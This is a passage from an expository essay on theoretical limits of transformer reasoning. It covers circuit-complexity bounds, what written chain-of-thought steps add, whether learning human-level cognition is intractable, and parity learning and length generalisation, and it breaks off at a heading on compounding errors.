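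Real models store each value with the same number of bits however long the text is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restricts a forward pass to AC⁰, so it can't solve even a simple problem like parity at every input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that a fixed number of bits also prevents a model from spreading its attention evenly over longer and longer texts. Most theorists therefore let the number of bits grow slowly with the length of the text.

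### Five objects and a series of swaps

Put five objects, A to E, in positions 1 to 5, and then swap the contents of two positions at a time.

| Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, they would have left C in position 1 instead of B. The order also matters with four objects or fewer, but the task can then be reduced to a fixed number of rounds of counting, which nobody knows how to do for five objects.

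The obvious method takes as many rounds as there are swaps. A faster method combines the first and second swaps into a single rearrangement, the third and fourth into another, and so on, and it can do all of this in one round. The next round combines those rearrangements in pairs, and after ten rounds 1,024 swaps have become a single rearrangement. Doubling the number of swaps adds one round.

This puts the task in NC¹, the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with depth proportional to log *n* and at most two inputs per gate. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-object task is among the hardest in NC¹, so if it were in TC⁰, every problem in NC¹ would be too. A log-precision transformer therefore cannot track five objects through an arbitrary number of swaps in a single forward pass unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

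Most researchers believe that the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains all of P. Merrill and Sabharwal's other examples of tasks beyond a single pass, such as solving systems of linear equations exactly, depend on similar conjectures. The limit premise of the three-premise argument is therefore a conjecture for these tasks, although it is a theorem for the halting problem.

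The words "every number" also limit what the theorem shows. Pairing needs only 20 rounds for a million swaps, and current models have several times as many layers. If a few layers are enough for one round, a model with suitable weights could handle any list of swaps that a person is likely to type. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their results apply only to large enough inputs. The theorem therefore does not explain why a model with dozens of layers would lose track after 15 swaps.

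### One layer and somebody's grandfather

A different kind of proof gives limits that don't depend on a conjecture. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of many people and the fathers of many women, then asks who the father of John's mother is. Answering requires finding John's mother and then her father, which mathematicians call composing two functions. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) prove in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that a single transformer layer can't do this reliably when the lists are long.

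They imagine the prompt divided among three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of fathers, and Xavier has the question about John. Grace and Faye may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen is the one who matters, so she has to tell Xavier the father of every woman on her list. With *n* women and *n* possible fathers, there are *n*ⁿ possible lists, and identifying one takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. If her message is shorter, at least two lists produce the same message. Those lists give some woman different fathers, and if she is John's mother, Xavier cannot know which answer is correct.

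A transformer layer is in Xavier's position. At the word "John", each attention head computes a weighted average over all the tokens, so the tokens on Faye's list affect the result only through what they contribute to a few sums. With *H* heads that each output *d* numbers of *p* bits, that contribution amounts to *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. The layer must therefore make mistakes whenever *n* log *n* is greater than *H*(*d* + 1)*p*.

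For a layer with 32 heads that each output 128 numbers of 16 bits, the limit is 66,048 bits. *n* log *n* exceeds this limit when *n*, the number of entries in each list, is more than about 5,300. With 10,000 entries per list, Peng and colleagues' formula implies that the layer gets at least 17% of questions wrong, averaged over all possible lists. They also report that chatbots made such mistakes with far smaller families, but the theorem does not apply to those cases.

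Real models have many layers, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this proof does not hold for more than one layer. A first layer can find Helen and a second can find her father. The same argument shows that one layer cannot read a long list of birthplaces and then answer "where was Einstein born?" if the answer has to appear at the last token. Models with many layers routinely answer such questions.

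For transformers with several layers, Peng and colleagues use a different argument, based on memory. A program can compute a forward pass with working memory proportional to log *n*, because it can recalculate values from earlier layers when it needs them instead of storing them. The class L contains the yes-or-no problems that programs can solve with so little memory. One problem that probably isn't in L is deciding, from a list of one-way roads, whether you can drive from one town to another. It is among the hardest in NL, a larger class related to L roughly as NP is to P. A transformer with any fixed number of layers therefore can't solve it for every road map in one pass, unless L = NL. Again, most experts believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

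*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) does not rely on such a conjecture. It extends the communication argument to a transformer with *L* layers that has to compose *L* functions in sequence. Each layer corresponds to one round of messages, whose length depends on the number of heads, how many numbers each head uses and the precision of those numbers, so a lower bound on the messages gives a lower bound on the size of the transformer. The proof assumes that each token can use information only from earlier tokens, as in most current language models. It does not cover models whose tokens can also use later ones. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a similar result for those models would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

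### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal concluded from their TC⁰ result that transformers are "not Turing-complete in practice", meaning they can't compute everything a Turing machine can. But they also state that their formal setup doesn't cover transformers that read their own previous output. Language models do this when they write a chain of thought, so the premise that they belong to TC⁰ fails in that case.

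In the swap example, the model can write down the new arrangement after each swap. To write the next one, it needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap. There are 120 arrangements of five objects and ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 rows covers every case. Every step takes the same amount of work, so a fixed number of layers is enough. A thousand swaps require a thousand written arrangements, or about 5,000 tokens if each object takes one.

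Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, were among the first to prove that written steps help in this way. They used circuit classes to show that transformers can't do certain mathematical tasks without written steps, again assuming that the classes differ. They then showed that transformers with written steps can carry out dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem first and builds on the stored results, as the 1962 method for the travelling salesman problem does.

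Li and colleagues made the connection with circuits more exact by showing that a transformer can imitate a circuit of *T* gates in about *T* written steps, roughly by writing down the output of one gate at a time. This works even with a fixed number of bits per value, as long as the number of values per token grows in proportion to log *n*. Unlike Merrill and Sabharwal's result, theirs is not uniform, because it allows a different transformer for each input length.

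They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Researchers believe three of them, including combining rearrangements of five objects, to be sequential. Without written steps, the models needed many layers for these three tasks or failed at them. With written steps, models with only a few layers succeeded. The fourth task, adding numbers and taking the remainder, is in TC⁰ and was easy without written steps.

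### How many steps it takes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it may write. If that number is proportional to log *n*, the transformer gains very little. They proved that it can solve only problems in L, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter limit, TC⁰. Given a list of 1,000 swaps, for example, the model might write down ten arrangements, which leaves about a hundred swaps to work through between one and the next.

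If the number of written steps is proportional to *n*, the model can imitate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once, symbol by symbol. The swap task needs 120 states and parity needs two. However, the model can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *n*² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

If the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. It can't solve more because it makes a polynomial number of forward passes, each taking polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that it can solve all of them by showing how it can imitate a Turing machine, using one written step for each step of the machine.

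A language model only adds to its text, so it can't erase and rewrite symbols as a Turing machine can on its tape. Instead, the model writes a log of each symbol the machine writes and each move of the head. Suppose the head starts on square 0 and moves right, right, left and right. It is on square 2 at the third step and again at the fifth. To find the symbol on that square at the fifth step, the model adds up the moves to get the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote at the third step.

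Attention computes averages rather than sums, which complicates the search. A total of 3 becomes 3/5 after five steps and 3/9 after nine, so the model can't directly match the two values, even though they represent the same position. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by storing a second number beside the first, 1/5 after five steps and 1/9 after nine. Both pairs are multiples of (3, 1), and layer normalisation removes the difference in scale.

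This construction uses simplified attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. It also assumes that a token can't attend to itself and that layer normalisation can be applied to selected parts of a list of numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limits hold with or without these assumptions. In the table, "log *n* bits" means a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's total length, including the written steps.

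| Written steps | Attention | Bits per value | What the transformer can solve | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | log *n* | Only problems in TC⁰ | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| None, or about log *n* | Softmax | Fixed | Only problems in AC⁰ | Li and colleagues |
| About log *n* | Softmax | log *n* | Only problems in TC⁰ | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| About *n* | Equal weights | log *n* | Everything a finite automaton can, and nothing that takes much more than *n*² time | Merrill and Sabharwal |
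| Any fixed power of *n* | Equal weights | log *n* | Exactly the problems in P | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Unlimited | Softmax | log *n* | Everything a Turing machine can | Kolaitis and Sengupta |

A fixed power of *n* can still be enormous. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, *n*³ steps would take a billion forward passes, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running that many is probably impractical. Written steps extend what the model can compute in principle, but generating them may take too much time and money.

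Other researchers have looked for the smallest number of written steps that a task requires. Peng and colleagues consider questions that apply the same function many times, such as asking for somebody's father's father's father. They prove that the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(*n*/(*Hdp*)). But the number of generations in their proof is a hundredth of that square root, so for the layer with 32 heads, *n* has to reach about 655 million before the proof covers even one generation. The theorem establishes that no fixed number of steps is enough for a single layer, but not how many steps a real model needs.

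### Designs that do without written steps

A transformer can also get more rounds of computation without writing out steps. A looped transformer runs the text through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, and the number of repetitions can grow with the input. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) summarises two 2025 results on this design. Looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of steps. They can do more than a chain of thought when that number is proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input.

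The swap example suggests why. A chain of thought produces one token at a time, but a loop updates the values for all the tokens at once, so it can combine the swaps in pairs and finish 1,024 of them in ten rounds. A chain of thought with a number of steps proportional to log *n* remains in TC⁰, so it can't solve the problem for lists of every length unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

Recurrent networks, which were common before transformers, don't have this problem. They read a text one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. To solve parity, a recurrent network only has to store one bit and flip it whenever it reads a 1. Hahn notes that recurrent networks can imitate any finite automaton perfectly, so they can also track the five objects without written steps. But each update depends on the one before, which makes training on large amounts of text slow.

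Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, though they call this idea speculative. Escaping those limits may mean giving up only a little parallelism, because ten or twenty rounds are enough to combine a very long list of swaps, and a network that needs only that many still does most of its work in parallel. Some newer recurrent designs try to combine parallel training with greater computational power. The developers of RWKV-7, a recurrent language model from 2025, report that it can imitate every finite automaton and still be trained in parallel.

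The limit to TC⁰ therefore applies only to a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers without written steps. An engineer can avoid it by letting the model write out steps, by repeating its layers, or by replacing the transformer with another architecture. The limits on computability and running time remain in all three cases.

### Universal computation and finite memory

In 2019, the same year as Hahn's paper, Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate every Turing machine. Hahn explains that the two results are compatible because Pérez and colleagues put no limit on how many steps the transformer writes, whereas he assumes that the number of steps can't exceed the length of the input. Their proof also assumes hard attention and numbers of unlimited precision, which no computer can store.

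Later work has removed the least realistic assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal mention a 2023 result by Dale Schuurmans for a transformer with an external memory. In the more recent experiment with Llama 4, a model that a company had trained for ordinary use, he and his co-authors used only the model's own output as memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention and log precision can simulate every Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of their output.

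One objection is that real context windows have a fixed size; Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of 256,000 tokens. With a fixed vocabulary, only finitely many different texts fit in such a window. A model that always picks the most likely token is therefore a finite automaton, and there are simple tasks that no finite automaton can do for every input, such as checking whether brackets match when they can be nested to any depth.

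A language model with a fixed context window is a finite automaton, but so is a laptop. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a window of a million, the number of different texts the window can hold has about five million digits. The number of possible states of a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has roughly 40 billion digits, but the laptop still can't match brackets that are nested more deeply than its memory allows. People call laptops general-purpose computers anyway, because the term describes what the machine could do with more memory, and because the memory it has is enough for most of what they want.

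Anyone who rejects the universality results because a real model is a finite machine also has to give up most of the theorems about what transformers cannot do. Those theorems are about inputs of every length. A model with a maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs, and a large enough circuit of fixed depth could have all the answers built in. You can treat the model as a finite machine or as one whose memory can grow, but you have to use the same description for both sets of results.

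### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All the theorems in this section are about expressive power, the set of functions that some setting of a network's weights can compute. If no setting computes a function, training can't succeed, but even if one does, training may not find it. Chiang and Cholak worked out the weights for parity by hand, and Merrill and Sabharwal also designed their imitation of a Turing machine rather than training it. The theorems don't settle whether training teaches models to use written steps well.

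Chiang and Cholak give an example even simpler than parity. The task is to say whether a string of bits starts with a 1, so the model needs to look at only one symbol. They describe a transformer that does this perfectly at every length, but the transformers they trained on it could fail on strings longer than those in the training data.

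## Whether reasoning can be learned from data

Developers find a language model's weights by gradient descent, a procedure that runs the network on training examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Even after a huge number of repetitions, the network may not learn a function that it could compute with the right weights, either because the examples are too few to identify the function or because gradient descent never reaches those weights.

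Examples alone don't identify a function, even when there are many of them. Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answer for seven of the eight possible three-bit strings. Two functions fit all seven answers, and they disagree about the eighth string. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible functions, every learning method does equally well on inputs it has not seen. A method can beat guessing only if it favours some functions over others and the function it has to learn is of the kind it favours. Researchers call this preference the method's inductive bias.

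No method can learn everything, but some method might still be able to learn human reasoning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that no method can do so in a feasible amount of time.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to use machine learning to build a system with human-level cognition. They make the task easier than it would be in practice, so that a proof that it is hard also applies to real engineers. They assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so some algorithm behaves as people do. Dr. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of situations paired with human behaviour, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

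A situation *s* is a string of up to *n* bits, and a behaviour is a string of some fixed length. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. The examples come from a distribution *D*. Given a way of sampling from *D* and a limit *K* on program length, the engineer must find a program of length at most *K* whose algorithm *A* satisfies

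Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

for situations sampled from *D*. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the probability that a behaviour picked blindly would be appropriate, which van Rooij and colleagues assume is the same in every situation. *A* has to beat this by a margin of ε(*n*), and the engineer has to find such an *A* only with probability δ(*n*). Both quantities must be "non-negligible", meaning that for large *n* they are at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*.

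This is a very low bar. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, only one of them is appropriate, and *n* is 100. If ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) are both 1/*n*², *A* has to be right 50.01% of the time, and the engineer has to find such an *A* in one attempt out of 10,000. According to the Ingenia theorem, even this is intractable.

### A perfect program or a useless one

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues admit is "somewhat unnatural". You can sample strings of *n* bits, each with an answer of 0 or 1. You also have a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of length at most *k* always gives the right answer, or no program of length at most *k*, however slow, is right with a probability above

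1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)),

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *n* = 10,000 and *c* = 1/2, the extra term is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. You have to say whether the perfect program exists.

It is easy to test whether a given program performs perfectly or only at chance. In this problem, however, the program is not given, and there are roughly 2ᵏ candidates. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

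Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could treat the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, set *K* equal to *k*, and use the method to produce a program from the samples. She would then test that program on new samples, repeat the process many times, and keep the best score. If a perfect program exists, the method must produce something better than chance in a share δ(*n*) of its runs. If δ(*n*) is 1%, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no good program exists, every score stays close to 50%. She can therefore tell from the best score which case she is in.

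She would have solved an NP-hard problem quickly, using some randomness. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it, just as nobody has proved P ≠ NP. If they are right, no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

### Decoys

Engineers build any system using either a fast procedure or a slow one that they cut short. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that no such system solves AI-by-Learning, so all of these systems, which they call "decoys", must depart substantially from human behaviour. They accept that some decoys seem impressively human, but say that the resemblance disappears under rigorous testing. They apply the argument to cognition as a whole and to reasoning and language separately, because people can reason about an unlimited range of situations.

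They mainly dispute the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice must at least have a tractable way to carry it out.

Two of them, van Rooij and Guest, repeated the conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI, and that common-sense questions are often enough to expose the decoys. They also argue that a model could predict human behaviour without explaining it. Radboud University's report on the article quotes their comparison with tide tables, which people used long before they knew what caused the tides. This argument about prediction doesn't depend on the theorem, but it concerns whether a model helps us understand human thought, and a machine could reason well without doing that.

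### Which distribution?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij and colleagues use *D* for two different distributions. *D* is the distribution of human behaviour when they describe the engineer's task, but in the proof it is whatever distribution a Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. Their appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on those other distributions, and then it would not provide a way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

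The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every distribution that a fast program can sample. As Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have long known that some easily computed functions can't be learned by a fast method. He compares the argument with satisfiability, which is NP-hard in general but easy when every clause has only two variables. To prove human behaviour unlearnable, you would have to show that it is one of the hard cases. But human behaviour has a great deal of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar.

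In the three-premise argument, the limit premise holds under the usual assumption about NP, but the requirement premise fails because building a reasoner doesn't require a method that can learn everything.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work just as well if we replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks have classified successfully since 2012. The theorem is about how difficulty grows with the size of the input, so a defender could object that ImageNet's photographs have a fixed size. Guerzhoy's simpler example, which applies to images of any size, is to decide whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can learn to do this by trying every possible threshold on some labelled examples, yet the same proof would imply that learning it is intractable.

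The low bar also creates a problem for van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet it. Suppose a behaviour is a reply of 20 characters, each a letter or a space. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ such strings. Even if a trillion of them were appropriate replies to some question, a string picked at random would be appropriate only about twice in 10¹⁷ attempts. A chatbot that gave one appropriate reply in a thousand would beat chance by an enormous factor, and chatbots do far better than that. Careful tests do reveal unhuman errors, but a system can make many of them and still clear this bar. One could reply that the formula concerns ever larger *n*, so no finite set of tests can refute it, but then it also implies nothing about the systems people have now.

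The proof also requires the learned program to be no longer than the perfect one it might be imitating. A method that could return much longer programs might beat chance even when no program of length *k* does, so its score would no longer distinguish the two cases. Engineers have no reason to accept this restriction, since they don't mind using a network larger than necessary.

Encryption relies on sequences that are easy to generate but that no fast program can learn to predict. In *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima construct an efficient method for extrapolating every sequence that an efficient randomised program can generate. The method depends on an assumption about time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a given string quickly. Because the method would also predict the sequences used in encryption,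 the assumption must be false if encryption is secure.

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, and the 2026 restatement relies on the theorem without addressing the objection. The original paper contains the beginnings of two possible defences. One is that *D* isn't completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to sample from it. Guerzhoy considers this restriction far too weak, since it doesn't even exclude distributions full of strings that no person would produce.

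The other argument is that the engineer's idealised task is easier than any real one, so real tasks must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy answers that van Rooij and colleagues made the task easier in some ways but harder in another, by requiring success on every distribution. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, described a presentation of the theorem in more cautious terms, saying that learning a model of cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This wording is closer to what the proof establishes, but every learning method in use makes such assumptions.

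Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. He thinks that a proof that learning human behaviour is intractable would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a system's design to favour some patterns over others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet check every part of an image for the same small patterns, which suits photographs. Some design may suit human reasoning equally well, and nobody has proved otherwise, though people may never find it.

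### Evolution and P = NP

People learn to talk and reason from far less text than a language model needs, so their brains must already have a suitable inductive bias. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, argues that there is no efficient universal learning algorithm and that evolution is critical for creating the structure that learners need.

In his taxonomy of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy uses evolution against claims of intractability. He assumes that a physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, which we observe only because we couldn't have existed anywhere else. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event.

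The fact that evolution produced human cognition is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no physical process could do so in a feasible time. Van Rooij and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that "creating" such systems is intractable. But the reply doesn't affect their theorem, because a task can be infeasible with one kind of feedback and feasible with another. In the theorem, an engineer has to reconstruct human behaviour from samples of it. Evolution had no such samples to match. Organisms survived and reproduced or failed to, and language was one of the results.

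Evolution and laboratories also have different resources. Suppose that finding a suitable design took 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or about 10³⁰. No laboratory could carry out that many training runs, but more than 10³⁰ microbes are alive today, and evolution has been going on for over three billion years. This only illustrates that a search too large for a laboratory can still succeed on a planet without a miracle. It is not an estimate of what evolution needed, and the microbes were not trial versions of a brain. Laboratories also have an advantage that evolution lacked, because they start with trillions of words by people whose brains had already evolved.

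A feasible route to human cognition would not imply that P = NP, because the particular problem may be easier than the worst cases in NP. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a complexity theory blog, claims that AI and other advances have already brought most of the good consequences of P = NP while codes remain unbreakable. If so, success at practical tasks is weak evidence about whether P = NP. I think evolution gives us a reason to doubt sweeping claims of intractability, but very little reason to doubt that P ≠ NP.

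### Parity from answers alone

Guerzhoy considers another way to repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, so perhaps human behaviour includes functions that nobody can learn from examples. For instance, a cryptographic hash function turns a text into a scrambled code that a person could calculate by hand, but no known method could work out the function from texts and their codes alone.

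But such a person would be following published instructions, and a training set could include both the instructions and her intermediate steps. Guerzhoy suggests that including such steps may make learning easier, and that removing them may make the problem artificial. Researchers have proved that including them makes parity much easier to learn.

In one version of parity, only some positions count, and the learner doesn't know which. For example, positions 1, 3, 4 and 6 might count in strings of six bits. In 110101, those positions hold 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the number of ones is odd and the answer is 1.

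The learner needs few examples. Suppose the strings have three bits and the answer is 1 for 100, 110 and 011. The first example shows that position 1 counts. The second changes only the second bit and has the same answer, so position 2 doesn't count. The third has 1s only in positions 2 and 3, so position 3 must count. For strings of 100 bits, slightly more than 100 random examples are nearly always enough, and a computer can solve the resulting equations in about a million steps.

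Gradient descent normally can't find the right positions, because it relies on the error falling as the network gets closer to the answer. Suppose a network uses positions 1, 3 and 4 but misses position 6. Its output is right when the sixth bit is 0 and wrong when that bit is 1, so it is right half the time. A network that uses a completely wrong set of positions is also right half the time. Accuracy therefore doesn't show which sets are nearly correct, and 100 bits have about 10³⁰ possible sets of positions.

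*The subset parity learning problem*, a post on a discussion forum, presents the theorem as a guessing game. One player fixes the network's design, its starting weights and the training settings, and the other generates the examples from a hidden parity. The probability that the trained network gets more than 51% right is exponentially small in the number of bits. The obstacle is the training method, since the hidden parity can be found quickly by solving equations. The post describes the belief that the theorem is about P versus NP as a common confusion.

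The theorem holds only under certain conditions, however. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that a specially constructed network, trained on one example at a time, can imitate any fast learning method, including one that solves the equations. Proofs that gradient descent fails usually assume that it averages over many examples and has limited precision. Nobody trains language models from starting weights as contrived as Abbe and Sandon's, so the proofs are still a fair guide to practice.

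### Parity with the steps written out

Suppose that each training example also gives a running result for the positions that count. For 110101, the running results are 1, 1, 0 and 1. The first running result matches the first bit in every example but matches any other bit only half the time, so the learner can identify position 1. The second running result depends on the first and on one more bit, which the learner can find in the same way. If 50 positions out of 100 count, the learner has to try at most 5,000 combinations of a step and a position. A learner given only the answers would have about 10²⁹ sets of 50 positions to choose from.

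Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) that recurrent networks trained by gradient descent can learn any family of tasks that breaks down into a reasonable number of simple steps, each depending on only a few earlier results, if the training data contain the intermediate results. Some of these tasks cannot be learned from answers alone.

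Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki extended this to a one-layer transformer in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024). Without intermediate results, any gradient method of limited precision needs very many updates to learn parity. One update was enough when training supplied the correct intermediate results at each step. A model that had to generate all the steps itself could still learn efficiently if training included extra data for checking whether the steps were sound.

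Chiang and Cholak's construction shows that a transformer's weights can represent parity with or without written steps, so expressive power does not explain why the results differed when only the training signal changed.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), by Nirmit Joshi and colleagues, is more general. It treats a chain of thought as the repeated use of one fixed rule for producing the next token. Because the rule is the same at every step, the number of examples needed to learn it doesn't have to grow with the length of the chain. Joshi and colleagues describe a simple class of rules that can express any computation when repeated, and that a fast method can learn from examples that show the full chain.

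These theorems assume that the data contain correct and complete steps. Human writing contains many proofs and worked sums, but it leaves out most of what people think, and the steps people write down may not be the ones they used to reach the answer.

Companies now also train models by rewarding them for correct final answers, whatever steps they write. Such a reward is nearly useless if a model can only guess at the steps. A random guess at 50 running results, each 0 or 1, is entirely correct about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Nikolaos Tsilivis and colleagues studied a more favourable case in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). They first trained transformers on parity examples, only a few of which included long workings. Learning the task by next-token prediction alone would have taken extreme amounts of data or computation. Rewarding correct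 answers afterwards made the models write out the workings more often, and they learned parity. The models had already seen examples of the workings, so this doesn't show that rewards can replace such examples altogether.

### Longer inputs than those in training

Suppose a model has learned parity for every string of up to 20 bits. The function "parity up to 20 bits, and 0 for anything longer" fits its training data as well as parity does, so the model's answers to longer strings depend on its inductive bias.

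A transformer that answers without written steps has a bias that makes parity hard to learn. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so the answer depends on every part of the input. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that, for long inputs, the weight settings that produce such sensitivity are isolated, meaning that a small change to the weights ruins them. Training tends to settle on functions that depend on less of the input. Written steps remove this particular difficulty because each running result depends only on the previous one and the next bit.

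Written steps don't remove all of the difficulty with longer problems. To write the 35th running result, a model has to find the 35th bit, which it has never practised if its training problems had at most 20 bits. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil et al., 2022) found that ordinary further training on short problems left models poor at longer ones, whatever their size. Giving a pretrained model a prompt with a few examples that included written steps helped greatly.

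Labelling each digit's position can also help. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), Sean McLeish and colleagues gave each digit an extra signal for its place within its number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their models added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. The signal made it easier for the models to line up the digits.

Theorists have begun to predict which tasks a model trained on short inputs can also do on longer ones. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Xinting Huang and colleagues consider an idealised training method that favours simple settings of the weights. They identify a large family of functions for which success on sufficiently long training inputs guarantees success on all longer ones. The framework also predicted quite well which tasks real transformers managed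 in their experiments. The experiments used small models and tasks with exact rules, so they provide little evidence of how far a commercial model can extend an argument in ordinary language.

A model can also extend its own training data. Nayoung Lee and colleagues, in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), let a model solve problems slightly longer than those it had been trained on, added its solutions to the training data, and repeated the process. The model progressed from 10-digit to 100-digit addition with no sign of levelling off. This works only as long as most of the model's solutions at each new length are correct, or the developers can filter out the wrong ones, because otherwise the model learns from its own mistakes.

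## Whether a model's errors can be corrected

Training never removes every error, so a model in use will sometimes fail on problems it usually solves. Some critics think this means it isn't reasoning, because real reasoning guarantees a correct result. Others argue that small errors accumulate over a long answer, or that a model used to correct another has the same limits. Most of these arguments show at best that some errors will always remain, and a system can be very reliable despite them.

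### The demand for a guarantee

Cheng (2025), in *Why Cannot Large Language Models Ever Make True Correct Reasoning?*, calls the reasoning ability of language models an illusion and argues that their working principle makes correct reasoning permanently impossible. *Beyond Formalism*, a critical essay on the paper, summarizes his argument. In his view, the premises in true reasoning give conclusive and relevant evidence for the conclusion. This requires a system of logic that connects premises to conclusions by their content, produces new knowledge, and tolerates contradictory or incomplete premises. Language models, he argues, predict plausible tokens and contain no such logic. They also have no built-in way to check whether their output is correct, so they can't guarantee that it is.

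Classical logic, the kind in most textbooks, doesn't meet Cheng's conditions. In it, "If 2 + 2 = 5, then Paris is in France" is true, although the sum has nothing to do with Paris, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Cheng favours "strong relevant logics", which require premises and conclusion to have something in common.

The word "conclusive" can describe an argument or the person who gives it. An argument is conclusive if each step follows from what came before, so a valid proof is equally conclusive whether a language model or a mathematician wrote it. If the standard instead requires a reasoner who is guaranteed never to give an invalid argument, people fail it too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap. Kempe had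 failed to catch his own error, but we would still say he was reasoning.

A program can check a model's proofs, because checking a proof in a formal logic is mechanical, in relevant logics as well as classical ones. This is a reply to anyone who defends Cheng by claiming that people can at least check their work, while a model can't. A system that let a model propose proofs, and released only those that a checking program had passed, would have the mechanism that Cheng finds missing. *Beyond Formalism* similarly objects that Cheng considers the model alone and ignores systems that combine it with symbolic logic. The checker would guarantee only that the conclusions follow from the premises, but people have no guarantee that their premises are true either.

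### Errors that compound

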